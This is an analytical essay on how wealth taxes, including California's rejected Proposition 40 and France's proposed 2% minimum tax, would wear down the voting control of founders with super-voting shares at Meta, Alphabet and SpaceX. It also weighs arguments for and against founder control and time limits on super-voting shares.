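The figures for Meta come from its *Proxy Statement* (2026). In April Zuckerberg held 341.8 million super-voting shares, which was 99.8% of that class and 13.5% of all Meta shares. The voting figures for Alphabet come from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which leaves out the founders' non-voting shares. Brin had about 360 million non-voting shares in February, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). Together with his voting shares, they make up 5.9% of the company.

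Page's 5.4% is a January estimate from Walczak's *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of wealth taxes. Walczak's other figures differ slightly from the spring ones: Zuckerberg with 13.6% of Meta and 61.0% of its votes, and Page and Brin together with 11.3% of Alphabet and 52.3% of its votes.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June stock market listing, forecast that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares took up their option to buy more. SpaceX (2026) later reported that the banks did so. Musk's economic stake is less certain. Fortune (2026) put it at 42%. The share counts in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Two Things SpaceX Just Admitted Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) come to about half the company before the listing, but the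 votes in the June prospectus fit 42% better.

A founder who sells super-voting shares generally can't pass on the extra votes. Alphabet's super-voting shares automatically convert to one-vote shares when sold or transferred, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). Walczak expects that Zuckerberg, too, would have to convert shares before selling them to the public. At SpaceX, only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive super-voting shares, Particle News reported. So for each share sold, the founder loses ten votes and the buyer gets one.

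### Meta: a majority that lasts about twenty payments

Zuckerberg casts 3.42 billion of Meta's 5.62 billion votes. Suppose he had to pay a single 5% tax on his Meta stake and handed over shares to do it. He would give up 17.1 million shares and 171 million votes, and the company's total would fall by 154 million votes. He would then have 59.4% of the votes instead of 60.8%. (Walczak's slightly larger stake gives 59.7%.)

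Hardly anyone else owns super-voting shares in Meta, so Zuckerberg keeps a majority of the votes until his stake falls to about 9.1% of the company. A one-off tax would have to take almost a third of his shares to end that majority. A yearly tax would end it after 20 payments at 2%, 13 at 3% or 8 at 5%.

These numbers assume that Zuckerberg pays the whole bill in Meta shares and owes tax on nothing else, and that the total number of Meta shares stays the same. The tax-free threshold barely matters for a stake worth over $200 billion. He might sell fewer Meta shares if he has other investments that are easy to sell, or more if he also owes tax on houses and private companies that he would rather keep.

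Zuckerberg's dividends, before income tax, would cover only about a sixth of a 2% wealth tax. Meta pays 52.5 cents a share each quarter (Meta, 2026), which brings him about $718 million a year, and the tax would be $4.3 billion at January's share price. He could also borrow. One of his holding companies has already pledged 12 million super-voting shares, worth about $7.5 billion, as security for debt, and he still votes them. Loans would delay a sale of shares, but the interest would add to the amount he eventually has to raise.

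Buybacks could matter much more. Meta spent $26.26 billion on its own ordinary shares in 2025, about 1.7% of the company's value. If Meta did that every year and issued no new shares, Zuckerberg's stake would shrink by only about a third of a percent a year under a 2% tax. But Meta issues shares to pay staff, and it bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025. Zuckerberg gets no new share awards and has a $1 salary, so his pay would not make up for the tax.

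Selling shares for cash would speed up the decline. Walczak estimates that a founder living in California owes about 59 cents of capital gains tax for every dollar of wealth tax. To pay a 2% wealth tax, the founder would then have to sell almost 3.2% of the stake.

In practice Zuckerberg could also win with less than half of the total votes. Meta (2026) reported that the owners of about a fifth of its ordinary shares did not take part in the May 2026 meeting. If they never voted, he could win while owning 7.4% of the company. More of them would probably vote in a serious fight over control, so 7.4% is the low end of what he would need.

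| Assumption changed, with a 2% yearly tax | Payments until Zuckerberg loses his majority |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Dividends pay a sixth of the bill | 24 |
| Capital gains tax on the shares he sells | 13 |
| A fifth of ordinary shares never vote | 30 |
| Buybacks at the 2025 rate and no new shares | 113 |

The last row is unrealistic, but the others suggest that a 2% tax would end Zuckerberg's majority in one to three decades. That would affect who controls Meta in the 2040s, but it would do little about the decisions he is making now, while Meta's board describes the company's aim as developing "personal superintelligence". At the May meeting, for example, one shareholder proposal was for a yearly report on the risks of how Meta uses outside data in its AI systems. The board opposed it, and the other shareholders, with 39% of the votes, could not pass it without Zuckerberg. Even after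 a single 5% tax, they would have had less than 41%.

Zuckerberg controls a small block of votes that a tax on his net worth would not cover. He has sole power to vote 639,347 ordinary shares that belong to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation he funds, but he has no financial interest in them.

### Alphabet: a thin majority with non-voting shares to spare

Page and Brin look more at risk of losing control than Zuckerberg. Neither has a majority alone, and together they hold 52.7% of the votes. They could sell only about 71 million of their 748 million super-voting shares, or 9.5%, before falling to half of the votes. If they paid the tax on each class of shares with shares of that class, a single 5% tax would leave them with 51.3%. A second 5% tax would end their majority, as would five yearly payments of 2%.

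The founders could instead pay by selling Alphabet's non-voting shares, which trade on the stock exchange. Walczak estimates that these make up about half of Brin's stake and about 40% of Page's. If they sold these shares first, Page could pay a 2% tax for about 25 years and Brin for about 34 before either gave up any votes. Their joint voting majority would last about 35 years under a 2% tax and about 14 under a 5% tax.

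The little evidence there is suggests that the founders would not sell in that order. In February 2026 Brin gave away 437,500 voting shares and the same number of non-voting shares. But that gift was about a tenth of a percent of his holding and did not threaten his control. A tax bill of several billion dollars every year would give him a much stronger reason to choose carefully which shares to sell.

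Dividends would cover about 12% of a 2% tax on the two stakes at June's share price, before income tax. New shares are a bigger potential threat to such a thin majority, because AI is expensive. In June 2026 Alphabet began raising money for general purposes, including AI infrastructure and computing power. It sold shares to the public and $10 billion of shares to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and arranged to sell more later. It split the public offering equally between voting and non-voting shares. Alphabet could issue about 778 million new voting shares, worth roughly $280 billion, before Page and Brin fell to half of the votes. All the sales it announced that month would add at most about a quarter of that number. Alphabet also pays its staff in non-voting shares, so a growing payroll does not dilute the founders' votes.

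Page and Brin have a majority only if they vote together, and a tax that reached only one of them would shift power to the other. If Page sold all his super-voting shares and Brin sold none, Brin's share of the votes would rise from 25.3% to 33.6% because Page's extra votes would disappear. The two would no longer have a joint majority, but Brin would be by far the largest voter. Something similar happens when members of the Ford family sell.

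Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board, but Sundar Pichai runs the company day to day and holds well under 1% of the votes. The founders' power is therefore mostly the power to elect the directors who choose the chief executive. They might use it rarely, and an outsider looking at ordinary decisions about Gemini could easily miss it.

### SpaceX: votes that a tax would barely touch

SpaceX makes rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, and it now owns Musk's AI company, xAI. In March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides of each deal, and whoever controls SpaceX now also controls xAI's models and computing power.

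Because other people own about 6% of SpaceX's super-voting shares, Musk needs about 11% of the company to hold a majority of all votes. If he sold his ordinary shares first to pay a single 5% tax, he would have about 82% of the votes left. Reducing his stake from 42% of the company to 11% would take 66 yearly payments at 2%, or 26 at 5%. With the higher share count from 24/7 Wall St., it would take 71 payments at 2%, or 28 at 5%.

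Even then, he would still choose most of the board. SpaceX's charter lets the holders of super-voting shares, voting on their own, elect and remove 51% of the directors. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to the company that this right lasts as long as a single super-voting share exists (CII, 2026). Musk controls that vote as long as he owns more of these shares than everyone else combined. Before the listing, the other holders had about 381 million super-voting shares, and Musk had 6.4 billion shares of both kinds. If he sold his ordinary shares first and the others sold nothing, it would take 140 payments of a 2% tax, or 56 of a 5% tax, to reduce his holding to their level. If the others sold theirs, he could keep control of the board with fewer shares.

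The charter also protects Musk's job, because only the super-voting shareholders can remove him from the board or as chief executive and chair, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters. They noted that boards elsewhere usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even when a founder has most of the votes. Meta's directors, for instance, could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. A group of pension funds pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune that, mathematically, Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his position.

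SpaceX can raise money without weakening Musk's control, because it has authorised 10 billion non-voting shares, Stacker reported. New share awards could also offset the effect of a tax. According to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks*, Musk will receive a billion more shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live on Mars. That is about as many shares as he would give up in the first eight years of a 2% tax. The conditions are extreme, but a board that he elects could set easier ones for the next award.

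| | Votes after a single 5% tax | Yearly payments of 2% until control ends | Yearly payments of 5% until control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 59.4% | 20 | 8 |
| Page and Brin, selling both classes evenly | 51.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Page and Brin, selling non-voting shares first | 52.7% | about 35 | about 14 |
| Musk, majority of all votes | about 82% | 66 to 71 | 26 to 28 |
| Musk, majority of the board | about 82% | 140 | 56 |

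On its supporters' timetable, the tax would therefore do most to break up Page and Brin's control, if they were careless, and would hardly affect the control of Musk, who has the largest fortune and the most votes. The size of a founder's fortune is a poor guide to how fast the tax would reduce his control, because in Musk's case the company's charter matters more than his wealth.

### What a vote is worth

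A tax on market value would charge founders much for control only if votes added much to the price of a share. This is unusually easy to check at Alphabet, because its ordinary voting shares and its non-voting shares have identical rights apart from the vote, and both trade every day. On June 2, 2026, the voting share closed at $361.85 and the non-voting share at $358.39, so investors were paying $3.46 for a vote, or about 1% of the share price. The gap was similar in that week's public offering, at $3.40, and in Berkshire Hathaway's purchase of about 14 million shares of each kind, at $3.61.

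The price is low because Page and Brin already have a majority, so the votes attached to ordinary shares cannot change a result the founders want. The founders' own votes would be worth far more to someone who could buy them as a block, but the shares lose their extra votes when they change hands. Justice White's point in the Byrum case, that buyers pay a premium for control, applies to a company whose owner can sell that control, which Alphabet's founders cannot do.

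A tax office that followed the market would value each super-voting share like an ordinary one, since its owner could sell it only as an ordinary share. The vote would then add $3.46 to each share's value, or $2.6 billion for Page and Brin together. At a rate of 2%, the tax on their majority would be about $52 million a year, out of a combined bill of nearly $10 billion. Even if the office counted all ten votes in each share at the market price, the charge would be about $520 million. Walczak thinks founders could argue for a valuation based on their economic stake plus "some control premium", but an appraiser would have to estimate that premium without any sales of comparable votes.

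A tax based on market value can also fall while the founder's power stays the same. If investors believe that a founder will use control badly, they pay less for the company's shares, which lowers the value of the founder's stake and the tax on it. A tax could avoid this by using voting rights instead of market value, as California's Proposition 40 tried to do.

### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends the super-voting shares by saying they let directors and managers concentrate on the long term. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor of management at Yale, and Steven Tian, a research director there, make a fuller case in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (2026). Their best example is Alphabet. For years, they write, Wall Street analysts pressed the company to cut its spending on research such as DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and Waymo, its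 self-driving car business. The founders had enough votes to ignore them, and the research later put Alphabet near the front of the AI industry.

That is a strong argument for anyone who wanted Alphabet to build AI faster. It is a weaker reason for the public to want two people to have that choice, because the votes that protected DeepMind's budget would equally protect a decision to release a dangerous model.

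Berle and Means warned that managers escape oversight when shareholders are scattered. Sonnenfeld and Tian also argue that a controlling founder solves this problem, because someone with a large stake and most of the votes can hold managers to account. This works fairly well at Alphabet, where Page and Brin can judge Pichai's performance and dismiss him, but badly at Meta and SpaceX, where the controlling shareholder is the chief executive and no one else has the power to oversee him.

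They admit that their evidence on performance is mixed. They describe the record of dual-class companies as a barbell, with some of the greatest successes in business at one end and notorious failures at the other. The failures tend to involve ageing founders who refuse to leave, quarrelling or unqualified heirs, or controllers who treat the company's money as their own. Of the ten dual-class companies with the best results over the past two decades, more than half have had the same controller for over 20 years, and all of those controllers did better after their first decade than during it.

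This does not establish that long control is good for a company. Sonnenfeld and Tian picked the ten companies because they had done well, so the sample could not include companies whose performance collapsed after a decade under the same controller. Most companies don't have dual-class shares, so their point that Enron, Lehman Brothers and most other famous corporate disasters didn't have them either is weak evidence. A useful comparison would need the failure rates of companies with and without dual-class shares, including companies that have disappeared.

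It can be hard to tell which end of the barbell a company is on. Sonnenfeld and Tian's warning signs include controllers who spend heavily on glamorous projects far from the main business. In 2025, Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its total costs, on Reality Labs, which makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. Reality Labs will look like DeepMind did at Alphabet if the products succeed, and like a founder's hobby that the other shareholders could not stop if they fail. Zuckerberg would bear about 13 cents of each dollar lost.

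The argument about incentives matters especially for a wealth tax. Sonnenfeld and Tian say that no controller tries less hard because a stake has fallen from 51% to 45%, and they are probably right. But Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about controllers with much smaller stakes, who have little to lose. Under a 2% tax, Musk's stake would remain for decades in the range where Sonnenfeld and Tian see no problem. Zuckerberg's stake is already close to the range that concerns Bebchuk and Kastiel, and the tax would keep reducing it for almost twenty years before he lost his voting majority.

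### Time limits on super-voting shares

The main alternative to a tax is a sunset clause, a time limit after which every share has one vote. Its supporters usually suggest seven, ten or fifteen years. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out a 2026 shareholder proposal for Meta's board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or another period the board could justify. The board recommended voting against it. The board also opposed a separate request to publish how each class of shares had voted, which would have shown more clearly what shareholders other than Zuckerberg wanted.

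On the day a time limit on super-voting shares took effect, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 60.8% to 13.5%, and Page and Brin's from 52.7% to about 11%, assuming that Alphabet's non-voting shares stayed non-voting. None of them would have to sell a share or pay anything. After 20 years of a 2% tax, Zuckerberg would have given up a third of his stake but would still have just under half of the votes. A time limit would raise no revenue, but it would end a founder's majority sooner than the tax, at a much lower cost to the founder.

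Sonnenfeld and Tian call the proposed time limits on super-voting shares arbitrary and object that a good leader does not stop being good after ten years. They ask readers to imagine a ten-year limit taking control of Berkshire Hathaway from Warren Buffett in 1975. But Berkshire had only one class of shares until 1996, so the limit would have changed nothing. They also write as though a time limit removes founders from their jobs, when it only lets the other shareholders remove them. A founder with a record like Buffett's would probably win the vote. Even without super-voting shares, Zuckerberg would have more than twice the votes of BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder that Meta lists.

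A time limit on super-voting shares is hard to get adopted. Investors can ask for one before a company sells shares to the public, when the founder still needs their money, but SpaceX's listing showed that they may have little leverage even then. After the listing, the founder can vote down any proposed limit, as Zuckerberg can at Meta every year. Legislatures could instead require a limit as a condition of incorporation, or stock exchanges as a condition of listing, but founders might then incorporate or list elsewhere.

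A time limit on SpaceX's ten-vote shares would also be too narrow. With one vote per share, Musk would have about 42% of the votes, slightly more than the 40% that the Ford family has used to keep control of Ford since 1956. Unless the limit also ended the special right to elect 51% of the directors, he would still choose most of the board, and the other shareholders still could not remove him.

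## California's Proposition 40: an attempt to count votes as ownership

A government can also let founders keep their extra votes but tax them on those votes. California's Proposition 40, which voters narrowly rejected in November 2026, might have done this. Most of it was an ordinary wealth tax, but one clause presumed that a person's ownership share of a business was at least as large as their share of its votes. Lawyers and economists disagreed about whether the clause covered the founders of listed companies. For some founders, the difference in tax would have been tens of billions of dollars.

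### What the Act would have taxed

A health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, sponsored Proposition 40 to replace federal money that California was losing for health care. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the measure, formally the 2026 Billionaire Tax Act, would have charged people worth $1.1 billion or more a one-time tax of 5% on their whole fortune. The rate rose from zero to 5% between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so a person with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. The state's fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars, according to its *Proposition 40*.

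The tax applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and to what they owned on December 31, 2026. The residence date fell ten months before the election so that billionaires could not avoid the tax by leaving once it looked likely to pass. The California Budget & Policy Center thought a court challenge to the residence date was likely. If a court found either date unlawful, the Act required the court to substitute the earliest lawful later date. It was therefore reasonable for a billionaire to leave during 2026 in the hope of avoiding the tax, even though the residence date had passed.

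The Act left out directly owned real estate, most pensions and retirement accounts, and up to $5 million of art, vehicles and similar property. Unlike the French and Spanish taxes, it had no exemption for owners who run their own companies. Taxpayers could pay in 2027 or in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance that would have brought the total to 5.75%.

Owners short of cash could also open an "optional deferral account". The owner would sign a contract with the state, attach assets such as private shares, and pay nothing on them at first. When the owner took out money or property, including dividends, the state would collect 5% of its value. The account could stay open until the owner died, and the estate would then have to settle it. The Act gave the state no votes in the attached shares, so a founder could have kept both the shares and the votes for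 life.

But only people whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could open an account. At a 5% tax rate, their traded assets had to be worth less than 5% of their taxable wealth. Many founders of private companies would have qualified, but Mark Zuckerberg would not have if his Meta shares counted as publicly traded. Some founders of private companies might also have failed the test, because the Act's definition of a traded asset included anything on an online platform that regularly matches buyers and sellers.

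### How votes became ownership

Section 50303 set the values. Publicly traded assets counted at their market price. Most other interests in a business went through a formula:

value of the stake = *p* × (*B* + 7.5 × *P*)

Here *p* is the percentage of the business that the taxpayer owns, *B* is its book value, and *P* is its average yearly profit over three years, or zero if that average is a loss.

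The disputed clause, section 50303(c)(3)(C), set a minimum for *p*, the taxpayer's percentage of the business. If an interest carried votes or "other direct control rights", the tax office had to presume that *p* was at least the taxpayer's percentage of the votes. The valuation firm Stout gives the example of an owner with 55% of the votes and 10% of the economic rights. Suppose the company has a book value of $2 billion and average profits of $400 million, so that the formula values it at $5 billion. A 10% stake would be worth $500 million, and an owner with no other wealth would not owe the tax. At 55%, the stake would be valued at $2.75 billion and the owner would owe $137.5 million, more than a quarter of the stake's actual worth.

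The formula would have undervalued a young AI company without profits, so the Act added another minimum. A company could not count for less than its valuation in any funding round or other sale of equity within two years of the valuation date, unless the taxpayer proved that this figure was far too high.

The voting clause would also have applied to owners who avoid section 2036(b) by giving away nonvoting stock and keeping the votes. An owner who kept all the votes would have counted as owning the whole company.

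Either side could replace the presumed value with a certified appraisal, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed value was substantially wrong. Stout notes that the evidence had to concern the stake's "actual value", a term the Act did not define, though it presumably meant fair market value. Appraisals were also risky. A taxpayer who understated the tax by enough faced a penalty of 20% or 40% of the shortfall, and the appraiser could owe up to 4% of it. Stout reports early signs that some national firms would refuse the work. The taxpayer's penalty did not apply to a disclosed position with a reasonable basis, but the Act gave appraisers no clear equivalent protection.

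### The $60 billion bill

In *California's Tech Industry Kill Switch*, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, calculated what the clause would cost Google's founders. He assumed that Larry Page and Sergey Brin each owned about 3% of Alphabet, which was worth about $4 trillion. Their super-voting shares carry ten votes each, so Tan multiplied by ten and concluded that the state would treat each founder as owning 30%, or $1.2 trillion. Each founder would then owe $60 billion, half of what Tan thought each stake was worth.

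Alphabet's proxy statement gives Page 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so Tan's 30% is somewhat high. Tan's 3% figure for their ownership stakes is much too low. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Alphabet had 12.1 billion shares of all kinds in April. Page's super-voting shares were about 3.2% of that total and Brin's about 3.0%. Tan seems to have counted only those and left out the founders' non-voting shares, which bring Page's stake to about 5.4% and Brin's to about 5.9%.

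Multiplying a stake by ten also miscounts the votes. In another of Tan's examples, a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, and the state would supposedly treat the founder as owning all of it. The founder would have about 53% of the votes if everyone else had one vote per share. The shortcut is more accurate at Alphabet, where 45% of the shares have no vote, so the average share carries only about 1.2 votes.

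Walczak made the same calculation with better figures and got tax bills of $54.5 billion for Page and $50.7 billion for Brin. Rather than half of each stake, the tax would have taken about 25% of Page's and 22% of Brin's.

Walczak and Tan both applied the founders' voting percentages to Alphabet's market value, although the Act's formula used book value and profits. Alphabet's profits averaged $102 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. If its book value was about $400 billion, the formula would have valued the company at roughly $1.2 trillion, less than a third of its market value. But in June 2026 Alphabet sold new shares at prices that valued it at about $4.4 trillion. The Act's minimum valuation, which was based on recent sales, would have replaced the formula's result with that figure, making Page's bill about $60 billion. Tan's total for Page was therefore about right, but only because of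 the minimum, which Tan did not mention, and a sale that took place after Tan's estimate.

| What the tax office multiplies by 5% | Page's bill | Brin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the founder's own shares, January 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Founder's percentage of votes, applied to the Act's formula | about $16 billion | about $15 billion |
| Founder's percentage of votes, applied to market value, January 2026 | $54.5 billion | $50.7 billion |
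| Founder's percentage of votes, applied to market value, June 2026 | about $60 billion | about $55 billion |

The bills are lowest if the shares are taxed at their trading price, as the Act's drafters said they intended. *Google cofounder Sergey Brin has spent $102 million* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts Brin's bill at $13 billion, which is consistent with taxing the shares this way at a higher share price. Both founders might have owed nothing, because they had reportedly left California before the residence date.

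### Which reading fits the wording

Three tax law professors, Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske, drafted the Act for the union. In an open letter answering the critics, they called it "simply false" that founders of public companies would pay tax on more than the market value of their shares (described in Sosa, 2026, *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*). Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, accepts that they meant to tax no more than market value but argues that the wording did not ensure this.

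The critics' best evidence is the Act's definition of a publicly traded asset, which covered assets that trade on an exchange, on a secondary market with frequent prices or on a platform that matches buyers and sellers. The definition applied to the asset rather than the company, so a listed company could have shares that were not publicly traded. Alphabet's super-voting shares, unlike its ordinary shares, do not trade on an exchange. If super-voting shares were not publicly traded under this definition, the voting clause applied to them.

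However, the definition also covered any other asset whose value the tax board found to be "readily ascertainable through similar means". A founder can convert an Alphabet super-voting share into an ordinary one at any time, and the ordinary share has a price every trading day. The Act defined fair market value as the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and a buyer would receive a share with one vote. Walczak objects that a super-voting share is worth more than that price to its present owner, which is true but does not change what a buyer would pay. The Act's stated intent to treat similar assets similarly also supports taxing two shares with the same economic rights at the same value.

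The drafters probably had the better argument, though the Act did not guarantee their result. The plain part of the definition did not cover super-voting shares, but the tax board had clear authority to include them and good reasons to do so. Stout calls the text "far from clear" but finds a strong case for using the trading price when super-voting shares convert freely into listed ones. Founders could not know in advance what the board would decide, because it declined to comment on a measure that had not passed. Galle told Sosa that a judge would rely on the drafters' public statements and "that last word will be our word". This was overconfident, because California courts usually give more weight to a measure's wording and the official materials that voters received.

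Page would have owed $60 billion only if a court found that he still lived in California, the tax board rejected both the simpler reading and an appraisal based on daily share prices, and the board's decision survived in court. That was unlikely, but a founder with $200 billion at stake could reasonably worry about it. The clause clearly covered a founder with super-voting shares in an unlisted AI company, although that founder was also the most likely to qualify for a deferral account.

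### Charging for control and breaking it up

If the tax board had applied the voting clause to listed companies, founders would have paid much more tax because they had control, but several of them would probably have kept it.

By Walczak's figures, the clause would have added about $83 billion to Page's and Brin's tax bills. Valuing the founders' votes at their market price would have added only about $130 million to a 5% tax, so the clause would have charged them more than 600 times as much.

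The clause is hard to defend as a valuation and makes more sense as a penalty for having many votes and little ownership. Tony Xu, who founded the delivery company DoorDash, owns 2.6% of it and casts 57.6% of the votes. Walczak estimates that Xu's tax would have exceeded the value of his whole stake, but thinks Xu would almost certainly have won an appeal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has 3.8% of both the shares and the votes, so the clause would have added nothing to his bill. Xu is an extreme case of the small-stake controllers whom Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about. Fox (2026) is similarly critical of these share structures in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*.

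Page and Brin could have paid even these bills without selling any voting shares. Walczak puts the total cost, including capital gains tax on the shares they sold, at $86.6 billion for Page and $80.5 billion for Brin. Their non-voting shares were worth roughly $87 billion and $117 billion. Selling that many shares would probably have lowered the price, and Page would have had almost nothing to spare. Even so, a one-time tax of a quarter of his fortune could have left his power over Alphabet intact.

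Zuckerberg was more exposed because almost all his Meta shares were super-voting. Walczak estimates a wealth tax of $48.2 billion for him, or $76.6 billion with capital gains tax. Selling enough shares to pay it would have cut his share of the votes from 60.8% to about 48.6%. A tax on the trading price of his shares would have left him with more than 58% of the votes, even after capital gains tax.

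Zuckerberg might not have had to sell. The voting clause applied to his shares only if they were not publicly traded, and in that case he could probably have opened a deferral account. Walczak raises this possibility, but cautions that founders would first have had to use their other traded assets to pay the tax, and that the higher valuation would still apply. That valuation could have mattered when the account closed, but until then Zuckerberg would have owed only 5% of what he took out. On his Meta dividends, that would have been about $36 million a year, and he would have kept his votes. The interpretation that produced the largest tax bills would therefore also have let one of the most exposed founders postpone most of his payment.

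The clause would also have given founders a reason to give up their extra votes before the valuation date. Page could have cut his bill by about $44 billion and kept his whole economic stake by converting his super-voting shares into ordinary ones. Other shareholders cannot offer founders a comparable incentive. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, without the super-voting shares, 96% of the vote in June would have favoured one vote per share, but the founders could ignore that majority. However, the Act let the tax board write rules against abusive transactions that turn a non-public asset into a public one, and those rules might have covered a conversion. A future tax meant to reduce founders' votes would need to state plainly that giving them up lowers the bill.

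### How founders responded before the vote

*Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that billionaires who had publicly left California by October held about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. Moving would have protected Page's and Brin's money from the tax if the residence date held, but it did not change their control of Alphabet. The law firm Foley & Lardner advised clients to review control rights and share structures that might trigger the voting clause.

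Meta redesigned its shares after a committee of independent directors negotiated with Zuckerberg, according to the company's October 21 filing, which Gioino describes. The committee found that he was not about to lose control but named the wealth tax as one of the main things that could change this. In August it offered a dividend of new non-voting stock that Meta would pay only if Proposition 40 became law and Zuckerberg owed tax. He wanted something broader to avoid negotiating again if other places proposed similar taxes. In September he told the committee that he would soon have to start establishing residence elsewhere.

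Under the final deal, every Meta shareholder gets one non-voting share for each share they hold. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his new shares at once, for any reason. In return he agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. The committee wanted him close to the company's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The fifth that Zuckerberg can sell at once is 10% of his economic stake. He would have had to sell about 8% of the stake to pay a 5% tax on its trading price plus capital gains tax, and about 36% under the voting clause. The size of the deal suggests that Meta's directors expected the state to tax the trading price, as the drafters said it would.

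The new shares would also weaken the effect of a future wealth tax on Zuckerberg's control. If he eventually becomes free to sell all his non-voting shares and sells them first, he could pay a 2% yearly tax for about 34 years without giving up any votes, and he would lose his majority at the 54th payment instead of about the 20th. The non-voting shares would not reduce a tax based on votes, because he would still cast 61% of the votes, but he could sell those shares to pay the tax and keep control.

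### The result

Californians rejected Proposition 40 on November 3, with 52% voting against it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, a constitutional amendment. According to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, it bans new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets and business interests, and new taxes that apply retroactively to a person's earlier conduct or status. The ban covers taxes enacted or taking effect on or after January 1, 2026, and only another public vote can undo it.

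Proposition 42 probably also prevents the state from taxing a founder's voting power separately from the market value of the shares. The petition summary in Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Taxes on Retirement Holdings and Personal Savings Amendment (2026)* describes a ban on taxing the "ownership or control" of personal property.

The result is weak evidence of what Californians think about taxing control. If the drafters were right, Proposition 40 would not have taxed the extra votes of Page, Brin or Zuckerberg. Governor Gavin Newsom and other opponents mostly warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them, and the official case for Proposition 42 focused on protecting retirement and life savings. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association were also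 concerned about how the state would divide the revenue. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. In the same election, Californians voted to extend a higher income tax on people who earn more than about $371,000, so they were not against all taxes on the rich.

Because Proposition 40 was defeated, the tax board never had to decide whether a super-voting share was publicly traded, and no court ruled on whether a state may treat votes as ownership. Supporters have talked about trying again in 2028, when they would also have to overturn Proposition 42. That ban does not bind Congress, which could still consider a national wealth tax like the ones Warren and Sanders proposed, and founders could not avoid it by moving to another state.

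## France's proposed minimum tax and Mistral: paying in shares

Since 2025 the French parliament has repeatedly debated a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million. The debate has mostly been about whether founders can pay it, whereas California's was about whether a founder's votes should count as ownership. Opponents often cite the French AI model developer Mistral, because its founders are rich on paper but have little cash. Gabriel Zucman, the economist who designed the tax, replied that they could give the state shares instead. Whether that would reduce their control depends on who votes the shares afterwards.

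### How the minimum works

Zucman described the tax under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Gabriel Zucman, économiste*, 2026). People with more than €100 million would add up the personal taxes they already pay, such as income tax and the tax on real estate. If the total came to less than 2% of their wealth, they would pay the difference. Someone with €1 billion who already pays €5 million would owe another €15 million. Zucman expects the tax to raise between €15 billion and €25 billion a year.

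The minimum tax would apply to the shares that give their owners control of a company. France's old wealth tax exempted these shares as "professional assets", and a study Zucman cited found that billionaires paid an effective rate of 0.005% under that tax in 2016. He would allow no exemptions because he thinks any exception would soon become a loophole.

An owner would need less cash than under an ordinary wealth tax because other personal taxes count toward the minimum. Suppose a company pays its owner a dividend worth 2% of the owner's stake. The income tax on the dividend reduces the remaining bill by the same amount, so the dividend covers both taxes, which it would not in Norway. Capital gains tax would also count, so a French founder who sold shares to pay the tax would have to sell only 2% of the stake each year, less than a Californian would at the same rate.

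Owners of established, profitable companies could therefore usually pay the tax without giving up any votes. Zucman told the inquiry that very large fortunes earn at least 6% or 7% a year and that almost nothing would change for their owners. He said billionaires' fortunes have grown by about 10% a year for thirty years and would grow by about 8% with the tax. This is a good answer to people who fear for French companies. But Zucman also told the inquiry that such fortunes are mainly a form of power, which their owners use to buy competitors and newspapers and to influence policy. The tax would do little to limit that power, because these fortunes would still grow twice as fast as the average person's wealth.

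Zucman also wants people who leave France to keep owing the tax for five, ten or fifteen years, minus whatever tax they pay in their new country. Moving abroad, as Kjell Inge Røkke did from Norway, would then no longer be a way to avoid the tax, although France might have to renegotiate its tax treaties first.

### Two years of votes

The National Assembly passed the tax on its first attempt, in February 2025, by 116 votes to 39. Euronews (2025) reported that the far-right National Rally abstained and few members of the governing parties attended. The Senate, where the right and centre have a majority, rejected the bill that June by 188 votes to 129, according to Orbitax's *French Senate Rejects Wealth Tax on Ultra-Rich*.

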